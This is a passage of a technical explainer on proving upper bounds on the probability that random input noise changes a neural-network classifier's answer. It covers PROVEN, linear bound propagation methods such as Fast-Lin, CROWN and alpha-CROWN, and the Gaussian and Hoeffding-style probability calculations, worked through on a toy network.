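# Bounding the Probability of Misclassification with Linear Output Bounds and Concentration Inequalities

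## The question: how likely is random noise to change a classifier's answer?

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of road sign. Inputs usually contain small errors from sensor noise or the rounding of pixel values, and these errors occasionally change the classifier's answer. Probabilistic verification is the study of how to prove a limit on the probability of such a change. One family of methods encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input, then applies a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how often a sum of random quantities is far from its mean. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines these two steps for image classifiers. Zhao's (2025) survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes PROVEN as the first white-box analytical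 approach, which means roughly that it works from the network's weights and needs no random trials.

### Scores, margins and a network small enough to check by hand

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's, so the rival scores higher when the margin is negative. A ten-class classifier has nine margins at every input, and its answer changes if any of them drops below zero. Most of the theory covers one rival at a time. This is only a minor restriction, because the chance that at least one of the nine margins is negative is at most the sum of the chances that each one is.

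The network computes the scores in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The bend at zero makes the probability question hard. Without activations, the whole network would be a single linear function, and the question would be about a weighted sum of random numbers.

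A toy network shows the parts. It has 100 inputs, all equal to 0 before any noise arrives, and two ReLU neurons. The value entering the first neuron is h1 = 0.1 × (the sum of all inputs). The value entering the second is h2 = 0.1 × (the sum of the first 50 inputs minus the sum of the last 50). The margin is

g = 1 + max(0, h1) − max(0, h2).

With no noise g = 1 and the correct class wins.

### Chance and existence

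Suppose the noise changes each input coordinate by an independent random amount, uniform between −ε and ε, where ε is called the noise radius. The failure probability is the probability that this noise changes the classifier's answer. With one rival and X for the noisy input, it is P(g(X) < 0). Worst-case robustness instead requires that no input within the noise radius changes the answer.

In the toy network, the two questions have different answers at ε = 0.2. Raising the first 50 inputs to 0.2 and lowering the last 50 to −0.2 gives h1 = 0, h2 = 2 and a margin of −1, so a harmful input exists. (The smallest margin within radius ε is 1 − 10ε, so worst-case robustness ends at ε = 0.1.) Random noise is very unlikely to produce such an input. The rival can win only if h2 exceeds 1, which is more than eight standard deviations from the mean, since the standard deviation of h2 is about 0.115.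 An adversary can make all hundred changes reduce the margin, whereas independent changes mostly cancel.

If no harmful input exists within the radius, noise confined to that radius has failure probability zero. The converse is false, as the toy network shows.

Zhao sorts research on robustness by the question it answers. Three of the questions concern the worst case: whether a harmful input exists nearby, how large the radius can grow before one appears, and which nearby input raises the network's prediction loss most. The fourth is what proportion of randomly perturbed inputs are harmful, and Zhao calls the corresponding property probabilistic robustness.

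Real networks show the same gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of robustness on 229 trained models in *PRBench*. One was a ResNet-18, a common image network, with standard training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.85% of clean test images correctly, but 0% after Auto-Attack, an ensemble of attack programs that search for harmful perturbations. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03, it kept its correct answers with an average probability of 97.64%. At radius 0.12 that average fell to 47.07%, so random noise can also do a lot of damage. A ResNet-18 trained on attacked images did better on both measures, with 46.34% accuracy under Auto-Attack and a 94.85% average under noise of radius 0.12. The averages use 100 noise samples per image, which is enough to distinguish 97% from 47% but far too few to tell whether a particular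 image fails once in ten thousand trials.

A failure probability is meaningful only for a specified noise distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a nominal radius of 0.12, the standard ResNet-18's average probability of a correct answer was 47.07% under uniform noise but 30.6% under Gaussian noise.

### Why the exact probability is out of reach

The failure probability is the integral of the noise density over every point where the margin is negative. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) write it this way in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* and call the probability of staying correct "generally intractable to compute directly". The shape of the region makes the integral hard to compute. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the margin is linear for any fixed pattern of these states. Two ReLUs allow at most four patterns, so the integral for the toy network could be worked out piece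 by piece. A single layer of 1,024 ReLUs allows 2¹⁰²⁴ patterns. Many never occur, but in a network of realistic size those that do are still too many to list, and each would need its own integral over a many-sided region in hundreds of dimensions.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, made the difficulty precise by replacing the integral with a count. They counted the points on a grid of allowed inputs at which the network breaks a stated rule. Under uniform noise, the share of these bad points is the probability of a violation. Their algorithm uses an existing verifier to check whether a region contains any bad points, then whether it contains any good ones. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the region and repeats the checks until every piece is entirely good or entirely bad. On a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a grid step of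 0.01, it found 8,951 bad points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%.

A grid over two inputs is manageable, but an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the same grid over all of them would hold about 10¹⁵⁷¹ points. Halving avoids visiting the points one by one, but the number of pieces can still become enormous, and Marzari and colleagues report that the exact method fails on even moderately large networks. Finding a single bad point was already known to be NP-complete, and they proved that counting the bad points is #P-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions, along with counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula.

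Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that probabilistic verification is #P-hard in general, but that this does not determine which problems people can solve in practice. The usual way to avoid the difficulty is not to compute the exact probability. For instance, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to enclose the true probability.

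### Bounds computed from the weights

For many purposes, it is enough to check the probability against a single limit. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, ask whether the margin stays positive with probability at least η. An allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to η = 0.9999.

A method for answering this question is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. Wang and Tsiotras classify PROVEN as sound but incomplete. Any statement it certifies is therefore proven, but when it fails to certify one, the network may be fragile or the bound may be too loose, and the result does not show which.

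A "white-box" method uses the network's weights, while a black-box method only feeds in inputs and observes the answers. An "analytical" method calculates its bound. A method can be white-box without being analytical, as with some samplers in Zhao's survey that use the network's gradients to steer their random trials. PROVEN is both. It uses the weights to derive one linear function that lies below the margin and another that lies above it, then applies a formula to the lower function to get an upper bound on the failure probability. It never runs the network on noisy inputs. Sampling methods do so many times, which lets them handle any network they can run.

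### What "99.99% confidence" means

A sampling method typically produces a statement like "with 99% confidence, the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴", where the failure probability is the chance that noise changes the classifier's answer. The statement could be false because random samples can miss failures. The 99% is its statistical confidence, which means that the procedure produces a false statement at most one time in a hundred. Boetius and colleagues call such algorithms "probably sound". An analytical bound needs no confidence level because it holds with certainty, provided the noise follows the stated distribution.

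*PROVEN*, by Weng and colleagues, reports certificates "with at least a 99.99% confidence", which can be confusing because the calculation uses no samples. The theorem gives a lower limit on P(g(X) > 0), where only the noisy input X is random. The 99.99% is therefore a probability over the noise, meaning that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. The preprint (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the same phrase but also states plainly that the method certifies the probability that the top prediction does not change.

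Weng and colleagues separately ran random trials to show that noise can fool a network even when it isn't designed to. They picked 100 test images that each network classified correctly, added random noise to every pixel, and tried up to 300,000 noise samples. The noise was either uniform on [−ε, ε] or took one of two values with equal probability at each pixel. Pixel values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so ε = 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. The table gives some of the results, as the share of images for which the random attack succeeded.

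| Network | ε | Uniform noise | Two-valued noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.25 | 25% | 72% |
| Same design, trained against attacks | 0.25 | 8% | 20% |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, sigmoid activation | 0.25 | 92% | 100% |
| CIFAR, 5-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.025 | 22% | 31% |

The 25% is the share of images for which at least one noise sample changed the classifier's answer, not the probability that a given sample does so. Suppose an image has a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ and so meets the 99.99% guarantee. In 300,000 trials it would fail about 30 times on average, and it would almost certainly count among the fooled images. The test is closer to the worst-case question, except that it samples noise at random instead of constructing an attack.

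The rates also vary in ways that noise strength alone does not explain. For one MNIST network with tanh activation, uniform noise changed the answer for 91% of the images at ε = 0.25 but only 35% at the larger ε = 0.30. The figures are a good reason to study random noise, but they are less reliable as measurements of how sensitive each network is.

### What such a guarantee is for

This question naturally applies to disturbances that nobody designed to fool the classifier. Weng and colleagues name data quantization, input preprocessing and environmental background noise. Quantization is the simplest case because its maximum size is known in advance. Rounding a brightness value to one of 256 levels changes it by at most half a step, about 0.002 of the full range.

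*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader category called data corruption, meaning unintended changes that arise while equipment stores, transmits or processes data. Its examples from the physical world include blur, rain, snow and shifts in brightness. A guarantee for independent noise on each pixel does not automatically apply to these, because a shift in brightness, for example, changes all the pixels together.

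The other motive comes from safety engineering, where engineers usually have to show that the risk of a component failing is tolerable rather than zero. Zhao cites IEC 61508 and DO-178C, standards that set acceptable risk thresholds according to how critical a system is, and the regulatory principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. For equipment that acts only when called upon, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, the usual measure is the probability of failure per demand. A proven failure probability seems like the right kind of number for showing that a risk is tolerable.

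The bound is still some way from a probability of failure per demand. It concerns one input, while that probability concerns the whole stream of inputs a system meets in service, including those the classifier gets wrong without noise. To get that probability, we would have to average over the stream and then account for backups, human oversight and the rest of the system. Zhao lists finding a rigorous way to do this as an open problem.

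The guarantee does not cover an adversary who chooses the input, because the proof assumes that the disturbance comes from the stated distribution. Harmful inputs can still exist when the failure probability is 10⁻⁴, and an attacker needs only one. Zhao therefore links worst-case robustness to a system's security and probabilistic robustness to its safety.

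## Enclosing the network's output between two linear functions

PROVEN gets its linear functions below and above the margin from linear bound propagation, a technique from research on worst-case robustness. Weng and colleagues list three existing methods for this, Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert. The methods differ in the lines they draw and the kinds of layer they cover, but all follow the same procedure. A verifier, the program that does the calculation, finds the range of values that can enter each neuron and encloses the neuron's activation function between two straight lines over that range. It then works backwards from the margin to the input, replacing each activation function with its lines.

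### A range for every neuron

A neuron's pre-activation is the value that enters its activation function. In the first layer, this is a weighted sum of the inputs, so if each input can move by at most ε, the pre-activation can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the toy network, g = 1 + max(0, h1) − max(0, h2), the pre-activations h1 and h2 each have a hundred weights of size 0.1, and both equal 0 at the nominal input. Both therefore range over [−10ε, 10ε].

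Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sorts ReLU neurons by their pre-activation range [l, u]. A ReLU with l ≥ 0 passes its input through unchanged, and one with u ≤ 0 always outputs zero, so both are linear over the whole range and need no approximation. Neurons with l < 0 < u are called unstable, and all of the method's error comes from them. Both neurons in the toy network are unstable at every positive ε because their nominal pre-activations are exactly 0, where the ReLU changes slope.

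Deeper pre-activations are no longer linear in the input. The method that finds their ranges with the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries ranges forward one layer at a time and lets each neuron take any value in its range regardless of the others. The ranges are correct but often too wide, because neurons share inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and let y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2. Each y ranges over [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic puts y1 + y2 in [−4, 4]. But the sum equals 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2].

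The loss compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split image networks across two processors, they used interval arithmetic for some of the inner ranges to reduce communication between them. For a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the output bounds differed from the single-processor result by up to 792, compared with up to about 6 for four layers.

Fast-Lin avoids much of this by treating each deeper neuron as if it were the network's output and running the full backward procedure on it. It computes ranges for the first layer, uses them to bound the second layer, and continues until every neuron has a range.

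### Two lines around each unstable ReLU

Above an unstable ReLU, the verifier draws the chord between the two ends of its graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u):

u(h − l)/(u − l).

The graph of a ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this chord. The line αh bounds the ReLU from below for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αh is at most h when h is positive and at most 0 when h is negative. The choice of α affects only how tight the final bound is. Replacing an activation with enclosing lines is called a relaxation.

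The chord is furthest from the ReLU at the bend, where the ReLU is 0 and the chord has height −ul/(u − l). For a range of ±r this height is r/2, so doubling the range doubles this error. In the toy network r = 10ε, and the chord for each neuron is 0.5h + 5ε.

### Working back from the margin

To get a function below the margin, the verifier replaces each activation by whichever line makes the total smaller. An activation with a positive coefficient gets its lower line, and one with a negative coefficient gets its upper line. In the toy network max(0, h1) enters with a plus sign and max(0, h2) with a minus sign, so

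g ≥ 1 + αh1 − (0.5h2 + 5ε) = 1 − 5ε + αh1 − 0.5h2.

Two choices of slope are worth following:

- α = 0 gives g ≥ 1 − 5ε − 0.5·h2. In terms of the inputs, the first 50 have coefficient −0.05 and the last 50 have coefficient +0.05.
- α = ½ gives g ≥ 1 − 5ε + 0.5(h1 − h2). The first 50 inputs cancel out of h1 − h2, which leaves 1 − 5ε + 0.1 × (the sum of the last 50).

Reversing the choice of lines gives a linear upper bound on the margin. With slope ½, this bound is 1 + 5ε + 0.5(h1 − h2), which is parallel to the lower bound and 10ε above it.

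A deeper network needs more rounds. After the last hidden layer's activations have given way to lines, the expression is linear in that layer's pre-activations. Each of these is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the verifier substitutes the sums, adds up all the coefficients that fall on the same activation, and only then looks at the sign of each total to choose a line. It repeats this until only inputs remain:

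A_L·x + d_L ≤ g(x) ≤ A_U·x + d_U.

Here A_L and A_U are rows of coefficients, one per input, and d_L and d_U are constants. Each replacement can only lower the lower function or raise the upper one, so the enclosure holds at the end if every single pair of lines is valid. Written out for a network with m layers, the coefficients of the lower function are the product

A_L = w · D⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ · W⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾ · W⁽¹⁾,

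where w holds the last layer's weights for the margin, each W is a layer's weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix of the chosen slopes. An always-active neuron has slope 1 and an always-inactive one has slope 0. The constant d_L collects the layers' own constants and the offsets of the chords.

Adding up coefficients before choosing lines keeps cancellations such as the one in h1 − h2. For the same reason, Fast-Lin can improve its certificates by bounding the margin directly instead of bounding the two scores and subtracting. Suppose the toy network's correct class scores 1 + max(0, h1) and its rival scores max(0, h2). With slope ½, the lower function for the correct score can fall to 1 − 5ε and the upper function for the rival's score can rise to 10ε, so separate bounds guarantee a margin of only 1 − 15ε. These two extremes can't occur together, because the first requires all the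 inputs to be low and the second requires the first 50 to be high. Bounding the margin directly guarantees 1 − 10ε.

### The worst-case certificate

Once the lower function is linear, its smallest value has a simple formula. At the nominal input x₀ it equals A_L·x₀ + d_L. Moving one input by ε lowers it by at most ε times the size of that input's coefficient, and the worst case moves every input in the harmful direction at once. The smallest value within the noise radius is therefore

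A_L·x₀ + d_L − ε‖A_L‖₁,

where ‖A_L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If this number is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in the region, and no input there can make this rival win. Repeating the calculation for every rival gives a certificate that the answer cannot change. (When the limit applies to the overall Euclidean length of the disturbance, the Euclidean length of A_L replaces the sum of absolute values.)

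In the toy network, both lower functions equal 1 − 5ε at the nominal input. The absolute values of their coefficients sum to 5 in both cases (100 × 0.05 for slope 0 and 50 × 0.1 for slope ½). Both therefore guarantee a margin of at least 1 − 10ε and certify every ε below 0.1. The bound is exact because the true smallest margin is also 1 − 10ε.

The toy network is an unusually easy case, where even interval arithmetic gives the lower bound 1 − 10ε, since max(0, h1) is at least 0 and max(0, h2) is at most 10ε. But interval arithmetic returns only a number. A calculation about random inputs needs the linear function's coefficients, which show how much each input contributes.

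On trained networks, the certified radii are well below the exact ones. Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on handwritten-digit networks, averaging over 100 images with a randomly chosen rival class for each. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.031. The exact average, which the slow verifier Reluplex could still compute at that size, was 0.078.

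For larger networks, the smallest harmful change was infeasible to compute exactly, but attacks give an upper limit on it. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the certified radius fell from 0.031 for two layers to 0.022 for three and 0.008 for four, while the smallest harmful changes that attacks found stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. The drop in certified radius is more likely due to accumulating error in the relaxation than to deeper networks being more fragile in ways the attacks missed, because each layer's loose lines widen the ranges from which the next layer's lines are drawn.

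### Why the lines depend on the noise radius

Each line is valid only over the range used to compute it, and that range depends on ε. In the toy network at ε = 0.05, the pre-activations stay within ±0.5, the chord above the second neuron is 0.5·h2 + 0.25, and the lower function with α = 0 is 0.75 − 0.5·h2. At ε = 0.12, h2 can reach 1.2, where the ReLU outputs 1.2 but the old chord has height 0.85, so the chord is no longer an upper bound. The old lower function has a minimum of 0.15 over this larger range, but the true margin at that point is −0.2. Reusing the old lines would wrongly certify radii between 0.1, the correct limit, and 0.15.

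If ε shrinks, the old lines remain valid because they still enclose the function on the smaller region, but they are looser than necessary. To get the tightest bounds at each radius, the verifier has to recompute the ranges, the lines and both linear functions.

This also complicates the search for the largest radius that a verifier can certify. In the formula for the smallest value, A_L and d_L usually change with ε, so the value is generally not linear in ε. In the toy network, A_L stays fixed because a range of ±10ε gives a chord slope of ½ at every radius, so the limit of 0.1 can be worked out by hand. There is generally no convenient closed formula for the largest radius, so Fast-Lin uses binary search. It tries a radius, raises it if certification succeeds, lowers it if certification fails, and stops at a chosen precision.

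### Choosing the lower slope

The chord is the closest straight line above the ReLU over a given range, so the range determines it. The lower slope can be chosen freely, and much of the progress from Fast-Lin onwards has come from choosing it better.

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, u/(u − l). Because the two lines are parallel, the functions below and above the margin have identical coefficients, and the verifier computes only one set. Weng and colleagues chose this slope to save computation. They also note that Wong and Kolter had derived the same procedure for computing ranges differently, using the dual of a linear program.

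CROWN drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the lower line the slope α that minimizes the area between it and the ReLU. That area is α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2, which is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN therefore uses slope 1 if the range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and slope 0 otherwise. This raised the average certified radius over Fast-Lin by 21% on a digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The computation took roughly twice as long.

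The area rule sets each neuron's slope separately, which can loosen the bound on the network's output. In the toy network, the ranges are symmetric, so every slope leaves the same area, and CROWN's rule breaks the tie by setting the slope to 1. The lower function becomes 1 − 5ε + h1 − 0.5·h2. Its coefficients are 0.05 on the first 50 inputs and 0.15 on the last 50, and their absolute values sum to 10. The guaranteed margin therefore drops to 1 − 15ε, and the certified radius falls from 0.1 to about 0.067.

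A better criterion for choosing the lower slopes is the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats every lower slope as an adjustable parameter and tunes all the slopes together to raise the certified lower bound. This method is usually called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes it as a loop that runs for a set number of rounds. Each round computes the bounds with the current slopes, moves the slopes a small step along the gradient of the output bound, and clips any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1. With no rounds, and slopes fixed at 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb, the loop reduces to an earlier method called DeepPoly. Every slope in the interval gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any round.

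For the toy network, the guaranteed margin is 1 − 5ε − 10αε when α is above ½, and 1 − 10ε when α is between 0 and ½. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1, gradient steps reduce α until it reaches ½, where the bound stops improving.

| Method | Slope below an unstable ReLU | Slope in the toy network | Radius certified there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | u/(u − l) | ½ | 0.1 |
| CROWN, area rule | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.067 |
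| α-CROWN | tuned by gradient steps | ½, starting from 1 | 0.1 |

All slopes between 0 and ½ are equally good in the worst case, although the coefficients of the lower function change with the slope. Under random noise, the choice of slope matters.

Tuned slopes can give tighter bounds than linear programming, which was long the more precise method. A linear program can impose both lower lines, 0 and h, on each ReLU at once, while bound propagation uses a single slope. Xu and colleagues explain that with the same ranges, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's answer. But the program's ranges must be fixed, because making them variables would make it nonlinear. In α-CROWN the inner ranges depend on the slopes of earlier layers, so tuning tightens the ranges as well as the output bound. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, after a modest number of steps the tuned bound is tighter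 than the bound from a linear program built on the initial ranges. They report that the calculation is one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving the program.

Better linear bounds can tighten the enclosure only so far. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, placed the existing verifiers based on linear relaxation in one framework, then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds the framework allows for a range of ReLU networks. Even these bounds left most of the gap between what verifiers could certify and what attacks could break. Closing more of the gap requires a method outside the framework, such as splitting an unstable neuron into its two linear cases, as Wang and Tsiotras do.

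### Other layers and other activations

Fast-Lin and CROWN were designed for fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Most layers in an image network are convolutions, which slide the same small filter over every position. A convolution is linear, so a verifier can rewrite it as one large matrix made mostly of zeros, but this wastes time and memory. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) keeps the coefficients in convolutional form while working backwards. With the same lines as CROWN, it produces the same certificate faster. On a four-layer digit network with 34,720 hidden neurons, CNN-Cert took 17 seconds per image and Fast-Lin took 173.

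CNN-Cert also covers other building blocks of image networks. Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts values, is linear once training is over, so it adds no error. A residual block adds its input to its output, so the verifier adds the corresponding coefficients. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several neighbouring values, is harder because the verifier has to enclose this maximum between linear functions built from the ranges of the values.

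The enclosure for max-pooling seems loose. For LeNet, a classic digit classifier, Boopathy and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.012 with pooling and 0.027 for a version without it. Attacks needed larger changes to fool the pooled version (0.171 against 0.124), which suggests that its smaller certified radius is due more to a loose bound than to a fragile network.

Smooth activations need different lines. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. Over an entirely positive range, CROWN uses the chord as the lower line and a tangent as the upper one. Over an entirely negative range, it uses a tangent as the lower line and the chord as the upper one. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point on the positive side, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches the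 curve on the negative side. No formula gives these points of contact directly, so CROWN finds them by binary search. If a point would lie beyond the end of the range, CROWN uses the chord instead. Zhang and colleagues report that this adds only about 20% to the running time. CNN-Cert uses more accurate lines for smooth activations, and its certificates are up to 260% better than CROWN's.

Many newer networks use activations that do not have this S shape, such as GELU and Mish. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) handles them by taking a line of any slope and shifting it up just until it lies on or above the curve throughout the range. For an activation f and slope s, the offset needed is the largest value of f(x) − s·x over the range. Because any slope works, gradient steps can tune it as they do in α-CROWN.

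Users no longer have to derive the backward substitution for each new network design. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) automates it, much as machine-learning software automates gradients. The program breaks the network into elementary operations, looks up a pair of enclosing linear functions for each, and composes them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the operations that a current verifier of this kind supports, including multiplication, division, trigonometric functions and softmax.

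### What the calculation costs

A single backward pass takes little computation. For one margin, the verifier multiplies one row of coefficients by each layer's weight matrix, which takes on the order of mn² operations for m layers of n neurons each. Li and colleagues compare the pass's running time to that of an ordinary gradient calculation.

The ranges take far more computation, since every neuron needs its own backward pass. For layer k, the verifier carries n rows of coefficients back through k layers, which takes on the order of kn³ operations. Summed over all layers, this gives O(m²n³), the total that Zhang and colleagues state for CROWN. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width by about eight. This growth is polynomial, whereas exact verifiers need exponential time in the worst case. For the digit network with two layers of 1,024 neurons,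 Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on one processor core in 2018, and the linear-programming method took 20.8 seconds for a 10% larger radius.

For a convolutional network with m layers, n filters per layer, filters k pixels across and images r pixels across, Boopathy and colleagues give a running time of O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) for CNN-Cert, against O(r⁶m²n³) for the equivalent fully connected network. The sixth power of m arises because the combined filter grows wider with every layer it passes back through. Ignoring constant factors, CNN-Cert is faster by a factor of (r/(mk))⁴, so its advantage for 28-pixel images and 3-pixel filters would disappear at around nine layers.

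Tuning the slopes multiplies the computation by the number of rounds, because each round repeats the backward passes. It also takes GPU memory, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify as the practical limit for current verifiers, which normally keep the weights and the coefficient matrices on a single device. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes, and bounding a network built around that layer, for a batch of 2,048 inputs, took nearly 27 gigabytes. In runs that also split neurons into cases, the tuned slopes took up more memory than the weights, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each neuron whose range it is tightening.

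## From linear bounds to a bound on probability, and the conditions on the noise

Once a verifier has linear functions below and above the margin, it can bound the failure probability without analysing the network any further. Call the lower function g_L and the upper one g_U, and suppose that g_L ≤ g ≤ g_U at every input the noise can produce. The main theorem of *PROVEN*, by Weng and colleagues, is then

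P(g_L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(g_U(X) > 0).

Wherever g_L is positive, g is also positive, because it is at least as large. The noisy inputs with g_L > 0 are therefore a subset of those with g > 0, and a subset cannot have a higher probability than the set that contains it. The same argument applied to g and g_U gives the second inequality. In their preprint, Weng and colleagues instead write the larger function as the smaller one plus a random amount that is never negative, and adding such an amount cannot lower the probability that the result is positive.

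The order reverses for the probabilities of failure: P(g_U(X) < 0) ≤ P(g(X) < 0) ≤ P(g_L(X) < 0). The right-hand inequality gives the certificate. If g_L(X) is negative with probability at most 10⁻⁴, the rival class scores higher with probability at most 10⁻⁴.

The theorem requires the noise to stay within the region where the linear bounds hold, and Gaussian noise violates this condition. The noise does not have to be symmetric or independent across inputs.

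### What the upper function is good for

The upper function g_U gives a lower bound on the network's failure probability. If g_U is negative with probability 10⁻³, then g is negative with at least that probability, and a claim that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ is false. Wang and Tsiotras, and also Boetius and colleagues, compute both upper and lower bounds on this probability, so their methods can prove or disprove such a claim.

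Some claims can't be proved without both a lower and an upper bound. Boetius and colleagues consider demographic parity, a fairness criterion for networks that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It requires the probability of a "yes" for a disadvantaged applicant, divided by the probability for an advantaged one, to be at least some limit, commonly 0.8. To prove this, a verifier needs a lower bound on the first probability and an upper bound on the second.

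The bound from the upper function can be very weak in practice. In the toy network with uniform noise of radius ε = 2, the rival class scores higher about 13% of the time. The upper function has mean 1 + 5ε = 11 and a standard deviation of at most 1.3 for any choice of slope. It is negative only when the sum of the noise terms falls more than eight standard deviations below its mean, so the lower bound it gives on the failure rate is practically zero. A larger ε doesn't help, because the chord's offset of 5ε grows as fast as the noise.

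### Computing the probability for a linear function

The lower function, g_L(X) = A_L·X + d_L, is a weighted sum of the noisy inputs plus a constant. Weng and colleagues compute its distribution directly for two kinds of noise.

The first kind is independent noise on a small number of inputs. The density of a sum of independent random numbers is the convolution of their densities, which is computed by sliding one density across the other and adding up the overlaps. For example, if the lower function is g_L = 0.3 + x1 + x2 and both inputs are uniform on [−0.2, 0.2], the density of x1 + x2 is a triangle on [−0.4, 0.4]. g_L is negative when this sum is below −0.3. The probability of that is the area of the triangle to the left of −0.3, which is 0.1²/(8 × 0.2²), or about 3.1%.

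Each input adds another convolution, and Weng and colleagues recommend the approach only when there are few inputs. A computer can convolve hundreds of densities on a fine grid, but a proof would also have to bound the error that the grid introduces. Wang and Tsiotras mention random sampling as another way to evaluate these probabilities for a general distribution. Sampling is easy, but the result holds only with some statistical confidence. For images, Weng and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability without computing the distribution.

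Gaussian noise is the second kind. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, even if they are correlated. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which lists the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. The lower function then has mean and variance

μ_L = A_L·x₀ + d_L and σ_L² = A_L Σ A_Lᵀ,

and the probability that it is positive is

P(g_L(X) > 0) = ½ + ½ erf(μ_L / (σ_L√2)).

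Here erf is the error function, which is available in any numerical library. For an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the mean must be at least 3.72 standard deviations above zero.

If the noise is independent with the same standard deviation σ on every input, then σ_L is σ times the Euclidean length of A_L. The slopes chosen for the lower bounds on the unstable ReLUs can therefore affect σ_L even when they make no difference in the worst case. In the toy network, slopes 0 and ½ guarantee the same smallest margin, but σ_L is 0.5σ with slope 0 and 0.71σ with slope ½. Slope 0 is better here because it spreads the same total weight over all 100 inputs.

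Correlation can matter much more. With slope 0, the lower function has coefficients of −0.05 on the first 50 inputs and 0.05 on the last 50. If the noise moves all inputs up or down by the same amount, the contributions cancel and σ_L is 0. If it moves the first 50 one way and the last 50 the other way by the same amount, σ_L is 5σ, ten times the value for independent noise. Each input's own distribution is the same in all three cases.

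Weng and colleagues tested independent and correlated Gaussian noise, and the reported radii for the two at the 99.99% level differ by less than 1%. The correlations they chose must have had little effect on σ_L, so these tests give little information about noise with a strong common pattern.

### All the rivals at once

The theorem covers one rival class. For misclassification by any rival, the definition used in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), the verifier can compute a lower function g_L,t for each rival t and add the bounds:

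P(the answer changes) ≤ Σ_t P(g_L,t(X) < 0).

This holds however the rivals' margins depend on one another. It overcounts only the inputs at which several lower functions are negative together.

With Gaussian noise, summing over the rival classes adds little to the required distance. If an allowed error probability of 10⁻⁴ is split equally among nine rival classes, each gets about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the required distance rises from 3.72 to 4.24 standard deviations. For 999 rival classes it is about 5.2. The split need not be equal, because a class with a very low score uses almost none of the allowed probability.

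To bound the overall probability of failure from below, it is in general safe to use only the largest of the individual lower bounds. Adding them could overstate the probability, because two rival classes that each beat the correct class at least 1% of the time may do so on the same inputs.

### Gaussian noise leaves the region

A verifier computes linear bounds for a bounded region, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. So with some probability, the noisy input falls outside the region, where the lower bound g_L may be larger than g.

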